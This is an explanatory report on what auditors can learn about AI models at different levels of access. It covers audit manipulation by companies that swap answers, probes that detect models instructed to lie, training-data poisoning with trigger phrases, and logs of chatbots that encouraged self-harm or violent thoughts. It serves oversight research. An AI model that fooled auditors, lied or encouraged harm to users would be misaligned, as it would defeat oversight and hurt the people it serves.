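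### Measuring a difference between groups

A common measure of fairness is the demographic parity gap. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that a model gives the favorable answer to someone in one group, minus the same probability for the other group. If a bank's model approves 60 percent of men and 50 percent of women, the gap is 10 percentage points.

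Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 classifiers on artificial data with five inputs, one of which represented group membership. They rewarded or penalized unequal treatment during training to produce a wide range of gaps between groups. Deeper access cut the probe's average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. More queries cut it by 4 to 10 points, as long as the probe had at least 10,000 parameters, and a larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points.

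This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs. The benefit of a larger probe may not carry over to real audits, though, because the probe had to learn from examples how to calculate the gap. An auditor who knows which answers went to which group can calculate the two rates and subtract one from the other, using almost no computing power.

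The need for data does carry over, and the bank example shows why. An auditor who tests a sample of applicants sees a gap that differs somewhat from the true one, depending on who happens to be in the sample. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. With n queries per group and approval rates p₁ and p₀, it is

√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n ].

For rates of 60 and 50 percent, this comes to √(0.24 + 0.25)/√n, or 0.7/√n.

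| Queries per group | Standard error | Range of true gaps consistent with an observed gap of 10 points (95 percent confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 points | −4 to 24 points |
| 400 | 3.5 points | 3 to 17 points |
| 2,500 | 1.4 points | 7 to 13 points |

With 100 queries per group, the auditor cannot rule out that the bank treats men and women alike, or even slightly favors women. With 2,500, the auditor can be confident that the gap is real and has a good idea of its size. Halving the error takes four times as many queries. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) cites a proof that, for sufficiently flexible models, no black-box strategy for choosing queries does better than picking them at random.

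An auditor with the weights could run as many queries as the hardware allowed, but would still need realistic applicant records to test. These can be hard to find under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. According to Cen and Alur, the auditor must use records of real applicants if there are enough of them, and may not guess an applicant's race or sex when the record is blank. The audit must also cover combinations of race and sex. If an employer has full records for 1,000 applicants, spread evenly over ten such combinations, the auditor has 100 in each, and the standard error of a comparison like the bank's is again 7 points.

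### Catching a company that swaps its answers

So far the auditor has trusted the company's answers, but a company that knows which queries come from an auditor could change a few of them to hide a gap. Godinot and colleagues proved that hiding part of a gap requires changing at least as many answers as that part multiplied by the number of queries in the smaller group. With 400 queries split evenly between two groups, the company can hide one percentage point by changing only two answers. In the bank example, hiding the entire gap would take ten changed answers at 100 queries per group and 250 at 2,500 per group.

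Meta has done something similar in practice, according to a 2025 Reuters report cited by Godinot and colleagues. It monitored the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads in its public ad library, ran the same searches, and deleted the ads they turned up. This avoided the cost of checking advertisers systematically.

In Goyal and colleagues' second task, the developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. To make the swap hard to spot, they chose a similar input for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. A probe that saw only the outputs scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or number of queries, because an output looks the same whichever input produced it.

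Deeper access raised the AUROC. On average across all the amounts of data and computing power, the score behind the answer added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. The first layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and so shows most directly which input the model was handling. These increases bring the average to only about 0.69, but that average includes probes trained on a single query per model. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but a larger probe rarely helped.

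How much deeper access helps depends on how carefully the company cheats. Goyal and colleagues also tried a cruder swap that used the nearest input with the opposite answer and ignored confidence. The substitutes then tended to be borderline cases, and a probe that could see the model's score caught nearly all of them without access to any hidden layers. An auditor who held the weights could go further than any of these probes by rerunning each query and comparing the answers. The experiment did not test access to the weights, and the auditor would still have to confirm that they were those of the model in use.

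Auditors can also catch this kind of cheating without seeing inside the model. They can include "canaries", questions to which they already know the model's true answer, perhaps because they asked it earlier as ordinary customers. If the company can't recognize the canaries and alters m of n answers, the chance that k canaries expose it is

1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ.

With 20 canaries, a company that alters two answers in 400 has about a 10 percent risk of being caught. If it has to alter 40, the risk is 88 percent. Godinot and colleagues therefore designed an audit that forces a cheating company to alter many more answers. The company answers far more questions than the auditor needs, and the auditor uses a cryptographic method to retrieve some of the answers without the company learning which. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) found that an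 auditor's knowledge of what the answers should look like also makes an audit harder to manipulate, though less so when the company has the same knowledge.

None of this stops a company from changing the model afterwards. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) studied a company that switches to a new model which gives the same answers to every question in the audit. An auditor who repeated those questions would not notice the switch. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically once the conditions behind them no longer hold, which can happen within days or weeks. They define four assurance levels. Only the highest lets an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and they consider the top two not yet feasible.

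### Detecting lies

The third task used four real language models (Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B). Goyal and colleagues took transcripts from Liars' Bench, an existing collection of honest and dishonest replies. In each transcript, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as "Bishkek is a city", and the model has instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. Goyal and colleagues kept the statements in the final test out of the training data, so the probe could not succeed by memorizing which statements were true.

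These are the average scores across the four models with the largest probe.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of the word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

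Access to one hidden layer with 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than 3,000 transcripts with no hidden layers (0.90). One hidden layer with 3,000 transcripts reached 0.98, and further layers added very little. On average, then, an auditor could make up for most, but not all, of the missing access with 30 times as much data. Computing power mattered least. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method with no hidden layers of its own, did about as well as the best probes.

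The averages hide large differences between models. With a smaller probe and 3,000 transcripts, the text of the reply alone gave a score of 0.91 for Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral. Mistral was the only model for which more data could make up for shallower access, as 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities gave a score of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for 100 transcripts with a hidden layer. For Qwen, 100 transcripts with a hidden layer gave a score of 0.98, and no amount of data without one came close. A regulator who based an access requirement on experiments with Gemma would underestimate the access an auditor of Qwen needs.

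Even a detector with a score of 0.98 can produce mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Such a detector could plausibly catch 90 percent of lies and wrongly flag 5 percent of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, then among 100,000 replies it would flag 90 of the 100 lies and almost 5,000 honest replies, so fewer than 2 percent of the flagged replies would be lies. This problem did not arise in the experiment because about half the replies were lies.

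Goyal and colleagues found a bigger problem when they tested the probes on three kinds of lies that were not in the training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In the first kind, a user announces a harmful purpose and the model falsely denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In the second, the model deliberately picks the wrong option, and in the third, it misdescribes its own character.

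On the deliberately wrong options, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance. Deeper access worsened the results for these two models, whose probes had done best with word probabilities and no hidden layers. More training data also tended to lower the scores of probes with access to hidden layers, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. The probe for Qwen, however, still scored 0.87 on false denials of knowledge.

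Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may partly have learned to recognize the instruction to lie. The probes were not given that instruction, but the model was, and its activations could contain a trace of it. If so, some of the hidden layer's advantage in the first test came from detecting the instruction, and an auditor would not have that advantage with a model that lies unprompted. The comparison between 0.90 and 0.92 should therefore not be used to estimate how much deeper access would help in a real audit. The case for seeing inside a model to detect lies is weaker than the first results suggest, at least until someone can train a detector that works on every kind of lie.

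### From the experiments to real audits

The fairness and manipulation results come from small classifiers with five inputs and artificial data. The third task uses real language models, but they are open-weight and considerably smaller and older than the closed models that evaluators most want to test. The same curves may not hold for a frontier model.

The probe is also only one way to do each job, and a better method might achieve more with the same resources, so Goyal and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound. In *AuditBench*, for example, the success rate of text completion rose from about 35 percent when the agent wrote its own prompts to 58 percent when a helper model wrote varied ones. That gain was larger than any from the white-box tools, and it required no new access.

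Someone auditing a single closed model would also lack the data used to train the probes. Goyal and colleagues trained the fairness probe on 1,155 models whose true gaps they had measured, and the lie detector was trained on replies that were already correctly labeled. In the experiment, "computing power" meant the size of a small network, which is very different from the cost of having AI agents read long transcripts, as METR's team did in the Hugging Face investigation. So the finding that a bigger probe rarely helped is not evidence that evaluators can manage on small budgets.

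The most important gap is in tests of dangerous capabilities, which none of the three tasks resembles. Charnock and colleagues expect that an evaluator who can turn off the filters and fine-tune the model is less likely to miss a dangerous skill, and that one who has time to repeat a test is less likely to mistake a lucky run for a real ability. They also point out that query limits on a public product can leave an evaluator with too few results to reach statistical significance. These are good arguments, but they lack a measurement like the ones above. To provide one, a company would have to let evaluators run the same capability tests on one frontier model at several levels of access and publish how the results differ.

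## What can researchers find out about training data?

Access to the model itself, however deep, leaves some safety questions open because they are about the training data.

Researchers can check whether the training data contain questions from a published test, which they call contamination. They can also check whether the data include private records or illegal images, which a model might reproduce or learn to imitate.

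Companies also train on web pages that anyone can edit, so an attacker can plant text there to try to give a future model a backdoor, an attack known as poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents could make models of up to 13 billion parameters write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Their largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens. If its documents averaged 1,000 tokens, an auditor who read 10,000 of them at random would have roughly a 1 percent chance of finding any of the 250. A computer search for odd recurring phrases would do much better, but it requires the whole dataset.

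A researcher who finds that a model flatters its users or explains a dangerous laboratory technique may want to know which training data caused this behavior. A company can correct the behavior more easily if it comes from a few bad documents, which can be removed, than if it comes from millions of ordinary ones.

### Checking whether a test leaked

With the training data, a basic contamination check is simple. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe a version of it for OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. In outline, the researcher takes these steps:

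1. Put the test questions and the training data into the same plain form, for instance by removing punctuation and capital letters.
2. Cut each question into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words. A 40-word question gives 28 runs.
3. Search the training data for every run, using an index so that the search is quick.
4. Flag each question that has a match.
5. Compare the model's score on the flagged questions with its score on the rest.

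Suppose the search flags 200 of 1,000 questions, and the model gets 90 percent of those right and 70 percent of the others. Its overall score is 74 percent, but 70 percent is the safer estimate of its skill. That estimate is still uncertain, because questions that circulate widely online may also be easier.

Searching for overlap between test questions and training data produces both false alarms and misses. The search flags a question that quotes a famous passage, even if the answer never appeared alongside it, and it misses questions that someone has reworded or translated. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions. The model scored about as well as GPT-4 on those tests, and the usual overlap search did not catch the rewording. Companies also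 make mistakes when removing overlapping text. Outsiders know only from OpenAI's own account that a bug left some of this text in GPT-3's training data and that the company decided retraining would cost too much.

Without access to the training data, a researcher has to infer from a model's behavior whether it was trained on the test questions. The researcher can, for example, write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model does worse on them. A lower score suggests that the model memorized the original questions, but the new ones may just be harder.

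*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a more rigorous method. The questions in many published tests could just as well be in any other order, so a model that wasn't trained on the test file should not systematically give the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. The researcher compares the probability the model gives the published order with the probabilities it gives, say, 99 random shuffles. If the model wasn't trained on the file, there is only a 1 in 100 chance that the published order will get the highest probability. Despite the paper's title, the method requires grey-box access. It also works only if the model was trained on many of the questions in their original order.

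Researchers also try to guess whether a model trained on a passage from the probabilities it assigns to the text. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested several of these methods on models with public training data in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* and found that most guesses were barely better than chance. So outsiders can sometimes prove that a test leaked into the training data, but they can hardly ever rule this out.

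A company could let outsiders check whether a text is in its training data without handing over the data. In *Data Portraits* (2023), Marone and Van Durme built a compressed record of a dataset, about 3 percent of its size, that researchers can query for a given string of text. The company could also run the search itself and publish the results.

### What openness revealed in LAION-5B

The best-known discovery of illegal material in training data came from an open dataset. In 2022, the German nonprofit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to captioned images on the web. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to child abuse images.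 Thiel compared entries with databases of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. He counted 3,226 suspected entries, and child-protection organizations that may lawfully handle such material had confirmed about 1,000 of them. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and fingerprints match only images that someone has already cataloged.

Thiel did not need LAION's permission to do this. Outsiders could not have done the same for an image generator with private training data, so the discovery is not evidence that LAION's data were worse than anyone else's.

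LAION took the dataset offline, so researchers who studied image generators had no official copy until August 2024. LAION then released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection groups.

Copyright has been the main problem for open text datasets. In 2020, the nonprofit EleutherAI released the Pile, which many researchers used to train and study open models. It included Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 pirated books. After a Danish rights group complained in 2023, the site that hosted Books3 removed it. In June 2025, EleutherAI and its partners published the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is openly licensed or in the public domain. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on it that did about as well as Meta's Llama 2 of the same size, which was then two years old. A dataset like this is much safer to publish but less similar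 to a frontier model's training data, so findings about it may not apply to frontier models.

Publishing training data exposes a developer to complaints that it could avoid by keeping the data secret. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) lists legal risk, reputational risk and competition among the reasons the leading developers refuse to share training data with researchers.

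### What companies disclose

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025) scores companies on 100 indicators, 20 of which concern data. These include whether a company discloses its five largest sources of each kind of data and whether any third party has direct access to the data. Most companies scored poorly on these indicators. But on the wider group of indicators that covers data, computing power and training methods, firms that sell mainly to other businesses averaged about five times as many points as the rest. Of the companies Wan and colleagues contacted, 30 percent agreed to submit a report for the index, down from 74 percent the year before.

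California's AB 2013 is one of two laws that now require some disclosure. Since January 1, 2026, it has applied to generative AI systems that came out in 2022 or later and that the public can use, including free ones. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets that covers 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points, when the developer collected them, and whether the datasets contain personal information or copyrighted material (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). The law sets no penalties, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

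The first disclosures gave little detail. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* gives a single description for all of the company's systems, so researchers cannot use it to tell one model's data from another's. It lists broad sources, such as public data and data from partners, and gives the size of the datasets as "trillions of tokens". Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure as more structured and predicts that other developers will base theirs on these two.

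The law may not survive in its present form. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California, arguing that the law compels speech and exposes trade secrets. In March, a judge refused to block enforcement against the company while the case continues. xAI appealed, and the appeal court heard arguments on November 18 but had not ruled by November 28. The Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech, sided with California. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should be more lenient toward laws that require accurate information about commercial products.

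The EU requires more detail. Under its AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. The duty began in August 2025, but providers of models already released by then have until August 2027. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty on August 2, 2026. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission will not audit the content itself, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific panel.

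The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, grades these summaries. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports the 39 it had found by August 7. The Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later reached 80 summaries, with 46 models still lacking one. The deadline probably explains much of the increase, but the Lab had complained that summaries were very hard to find, so some may have been online earlier.

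The Lab gives each summary one grade for transparency and another for usefulness. Small open developers did best. Pleias, a French company, got an A+ on both for one of its summaries, and the Swiss consortium behind the open model Apertus got an A and an A+. Most summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. In August, the Lab found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. The section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child abuse material.

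### Reading one summary

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and dates from September 2, the day before the model went on sale in the EU. The text portion of the training data contains "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of the three size ranges on the form. The only public dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a nonprofit of the same name collects. For the sites it crawled itself, OpenAI gives categories such as "legal and government resources".

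| Safety question | What OpenAI discloses | How far this answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Did test questions leak into the data? | Nothing about overlap with tests. "Some data" date from as late as August 6, 2026. | Not at all, for any test published before that date |
| Do the data contain private or illegal material? | They may include people's conversations with ChatGPT and Codex, depending on users' settings. Filters reduce personal information. Screening for illegal content "may include" four listed techniques. | Partly. Private conversations may be present, but OpenAI does not report what its filters caught or which techniques it used. |
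| Did anyone poison the data? | Filtering for "quality and safety", with no mention of poisoning | Not at all |
| Where did a behavior come from? | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 wrote some of the training data, and so did experienced professionals. | It offers a few leads, without amounts or examples. |

The names of the older models are probably the most useful detail for safety research. If GPT-6 Astra behaves in an unusual way that GPT-5.6 also did, a researcher has reason to suspect the data that GPT-5.6 generated. But OpenAI also used internal and third-party models that it does not name. Public information about GPT-5.6's own training data is also limited. The AI Accountability Lab found a summary for one version, GPT-5.6 Luna, but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI may not have to publish a separate summary for Sol if it built Sol from Luna.

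Common Crawl publishes its archive in dated editions that anyone can download. If OpenAI said which editions it used, outside researchers could search them for test questions, illegal links and signs of poisoning. They could rule out Common Crawl as the source of any page missing from those editions, though finding a page there would not prove that it had passed OpenAI's filters.

The dates in the summary are also puzzling. OpenAI says its crawling ran from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015, and it announced GPTBot, the only crawler it names, in 2023. According to Popular AI, OpenAI dates the start of its data collection to around 2018 in its California disclosure. The 2013 date may refer to older pages or to someone else's crawl. A regulator could clear this up by asking OpenAI.

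Even an A+ summary would not be enough for a contamination check, which requires the text itself or a way to search it. These summaries are better suited to copyright holders, who mainly want to know whether a company took material from their sites.

### Studying open models instead

Researchers who need the text can use models with public training data, such as Ai2's OLMo, and run every check described above. Ai2's OLMoTrace tool (2025) takes a reply from an OLMo model and within seconds finds passages in the training data that match parts of it word for word. If the model makes a false claim, the user can often see which pages contain it. A match shows that the model was trained on those words, but not that those pages caused the reply.

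Researchers can establish what effect training data has by changing the data and training again. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with little loss in other skills, and the knowledge was hard to restore even with extensive further training. Researchers could not have learned this through an API alone.

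Researchers can use open models to learn how contamination or poisoning works in general, but they cannot find out whether a particular company's data are contaminated. Retraining even a modest model also costs far more than most academic groups can spend on a single experiment.

### Getting text back out of closed models

Models memorize some of their training data, so researchers can sometimes get a model to reproduce passages from it. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports attempts to do this with four commercial models. The researchers measured how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* the models reproduced in long, nearly exact passages.

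| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did it comply with a plain request? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 percent | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 percent | Yes |
| Grok 3 | 70.3 percent | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 percent | No |

A model is extremely unlikely to produce most of a novel by chance, so the high figures are strong evidence that the text was in the training data. Researchers cannot tell from them whether the company bought the book, downloaded a pirated copy or collected the text from the many websites that quote it. The 4 percent figure for GPT-4.1 is much harder to interpret because the model eventually refused to continue, so the figure may reflect its safeguards more than how much it memorized. The researchers also used different settings for each model, so the figures don't reliably rank the models by how much they memorized.

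Extraction works best on text that appears many times in the data, such as a famous novel. A single medical record or a few hundred poisoned pages may affect a model even if it never reproduces them word for word. Researchers can therefore use extraction to show that a company's denial is false, but it is a poor way to audit a dataset.

### When websites shut out crawlers

Researchers could also try to build their own datasets from the same websites that the companies used, but this is becoming more difficult. Most large sites have a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers the owner does not want and the pages they should avoid. Compliance is voluntary, but universities and nonprofits generally follow the file, partly because ignoring it may carry legal risk.

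In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) tracked both these files and terms of service for 14,000 web domains. The domains were sources for three widely used training datasets, including C4, which Google made from a 2019 edition of Common Crawl. In the year to April 2024, site owners fully blocked AI crawlers from about 5 percent of all the text in C4. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was 28 percent. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of C4.

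The restrictions have spread since then, at least among news sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that the share of reputable sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to almost 60 percent in May 2025, compared with only about 9 percent of misinformation sites. Its figures cover different sites and a looser kind of restriction than those in *Consent in Crisis*, so the two sets do not form a single trend. But they suggest that anyone who assembles a dataset today and respects the files will get less good journalism and proportionally more misinformation than a few years ago.

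Most publishers put up these barriers to stop AI companies, but robots.txt identifies crawlers by name and has no standard way to allow research while forbidding commercial training. Many sites block Common Crawl because AI companies train on its archive, so academics who rely on it lose those pages too. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages, has the same problem. In January 2026, Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, counted 241 news sites that blocked at least one of the Archive's crawlers, though one newspaper company owned 87 percent of those sites.

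Large developers can pay publishers for a license to get around websites' restrictions on data collection, and they still have whatever they collected before the restrictions began. A university researcher who starts now cannot pay for a license and has no earlier collection, so they cannot rebuild an older model's training data from the live web.

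## What can researchers learn about how people use AI systems?

Researchers who cannot see a company's training data can sometimes study an open dataset instead. But they have no close substitute for usage data, because only the company that runs a chatbot has records of all its conversations.

These records matter because laboratory tests leave out real users. A tester can write 500 messages from imaginary people in crisis and count the bad replies, but that does not show how often real people send such messages, who they are, or how long they had already been talking to the chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages, about 20,000 per person. Declarations of romantic interest and claims by the chatbot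 to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. Safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on, or people may talk for longer when a chatbot behaves this way. Either way, a test that stops after ten messages would miss the pattern.

### How often do chatbots fail people in distress?

To measure how often chatbots respond badly to users in distress, a researcher would divide the number of bad replies to those users by the total number of replies to them.

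OpenAI has published some data on how people use ChatGPT. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Its *How people are using ChatGPT* reports 700 million weekly users, so 0.15 percent is about a million people.

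These figures help with the denominator, but for the numerator OpenAI published only a relative change. It estimated that an update and other safeguards had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65 percent. That could mean a drop from 10 percent to 3.5 percent or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent, and outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth. OpenAI also reported that the new model met its standards in 91 percent of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent. But it deliberately chose difficult cases and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

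OpenAI also set the standards itself. It consulted clinicians, but they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time when rating the model's replies. An outside team with the same logs could reasonably arrive at a different rate.

Converting a weekly figure into a yearly one requires following the same accounts over time. If the same people show signs of suicidal intent every week, the yearly share is still about 0.15 percent. If different people do so each week, it could be as high as 52 × 0.15, or 7.8 percent.

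| What the researcher needs | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Conversations in which users show distress | Each company, for its own product |
| Bad replies in those conversations | The company has the text, but clinicians have to judge it |
| What the user and chatbot wrote earlier | The company and the user, unless the user deleted it |
| The user's age, health and circumstances | The user; the company knows only part of this |
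| What the user did afterwards | The user, family members, hospitals and coroners |

Surveys can reach users of any chatbot. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, 19.2 percent of young Americans said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 63.3 percent had told nobody, so a count based on reports from doctors or parents would miss most of them. Almost 92 percent of the users found the advice somewhat or very helpful, but a person in crisis may be a poor judge of whether a reply was safe, and researchers can't recover what the chatbot wrote from a survey.

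Published estimates also measure different things. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a developer's estimate that 0.01 percent of messages indicate possible psychosis or mania with a survey in which 72 percent of teenagers had used chatbots as "companions". Both could be correct, but a legislator who saw only one would get a misleading idea of the problem.

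### Conversations that outsiders can read

Two public collections of conversations have supported much of the research on chatbot use. *WildChat* (2024) gathered conversations from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gathered them from a chatbot demonstration and from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models. Researchers can also ask people to donate their chat histories, which most large chatbots let users download.

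| Source | Size | How researchers got the data | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WildChat*, first version | 1 million conversations | Free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, April 2023 to May 2024 | People who wanted free access through a third party |
| *LMSYS-Chat-1M* | 1 million conversations from 210,000 internet addresses | Public websites with 25 models, April to August 2023 | Visitors who came to test the models |
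| Donated histories | A few hundred to about 1,250 people in recent studies | Users download and hand over their own records | Regular users who are willing to share |
| Surveys | Depends on the survey | Users answer questions | Faulty memory, and reluctance to admit some uses |

Anyone can download the public collections, read the conversations and check someone else's analysis, but the users in each are unusual. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that *LMSYS-Chat-1M* sessions tend to start with hostile or explicit prompts, as one might expect from people probing a model. *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that WildChat's free access may have attracted people with sensitive or forbidden requests. Counting harmful requests in either collection would therefore probably overestimate the rate among the general public.

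The collections also become outdated. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) drew its 100,000 conversations from the first version of WildChat, so it describes models that were two or more years old. A later version has 4.8 million conversations, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge unexplained spikes in its later traffic and used only the data from before September 2024. WildChat has no user accounts, so the researchers had to link conversations by scrambled internet addresses, which several people may share. They used WildChat because their main dataset, from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, could not be released, so outsiders can check their findings on WildChat but not on Copilot.

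Donated histories are more recent, and often cover everything a person has written to a chatbot. People in the EU have a legal right to a copy of their personal data. Researchers have used this right to collect histories from 300 ChatGPT users for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) and from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek for *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026). For *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria donated 202,590 conversations. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), researchers instead bought access to histories from a commercial panel that pays people to share them.

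Researchers can also ask donors about themselves and, with the donors' consent, link their chats to other records. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) linked people's ChatGPT histories to their work on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Researchers could link chats to health records in the same way.

Finding enough willing people is difficult. In the Prolific project, 767 of 2,884 eligible participants (27 percent) finished the first study and donated their history. When the researchers went back to those 767, they received 425 histories. People who have told nobody about asking a chatbot for help may be especially unlikely to donate. Even without that bias, at OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent, only about two of 1,252 donors would discuss suicidal plans in a typical week.

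Moore and colleagues avoided this problem by studying 19 people who had already been harmed, some of whom they found through a support group. A random sample of 19 people could not have provided the same evidence. They found 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts, and a few cases in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Because the participants were selected for having been harmed, these figures are almost no help in estimating the risk to an ordinary user.

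Such logs can still improve laboratory tests. *DelusionEval* (2026) turned transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals into 677 conversation histories and had newer models continue them. The newer models still behaved in ways associated with such spirals. This test is much more realistic than one using a single invented message, but it can't show how many people have conversations like these.

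### What companies publish about their users

Companies can draw random samples from their own traffic, so they don't have to rely on volunteers, who may not be typical users. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used a large sample of conversations to report what people use ChatGPT for. The team, all from OpenAI except the Harvard economist David Deming, removed personal details and had language models sort the messages into categories. According to the HBS AI Institute, no member of the team saw the content of a message.

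OpenAI now publishes regular statistics of this kind under the name Signals. The current release, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), has an open license, and OpenAI says the sample runs from July 2024 to September 2026. Anyone can reanalyze the statistics, but they cannot check whether the classifier put a message in the right category or apply a new category to the same messages.

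The sample also omits some of the people who matter most for safety. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, which describes an earlier release, lists the exclusions: business accounts, users who gave their age as under 18, people who opted out of having their messages used for training, deleted conversations, and accounts that OpenAI had banned or deactivated. There are good privacy reasons for most of these exclusions, but they would leave out a teenager in crisis, or an adult in crisis who deleted the conversation the next day. The sample is also small for studying rare events. It included 100,000 conversations from each month, so if one message from each went to the classifier, about 50 a month would contain signs of suicidal thoughts.

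Anthropic uses a tool called Clio, now renamed Anthropic Insights, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, in *Clio*, designed to study conversations without people reading them. It works in these steps:

1. A researcher writes a question, such as "What task is the user working on?"
2. Claude answers the question for every conversation in a sample.
3. The software groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a description of each.
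4. The software drops or merges clusters with too few users or conversations.
5. The researcher receives the descriptions and the number of conversations in each cluster.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on the work tasks that people bring to Claude, uses the same tool. Anthropic chooses the questions and publishes aggregate data. Outsiders can analyze the data themselves, with the same limits as for Signals.

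### Outside researchers and company logs in 2026

Two new programs let outsiders choose at least some of the questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot with a Stanford group that studies social uses of language technology, an Oxford group that studies human thought, and METR. Each group designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic ran the analyses and gave the groups the results.

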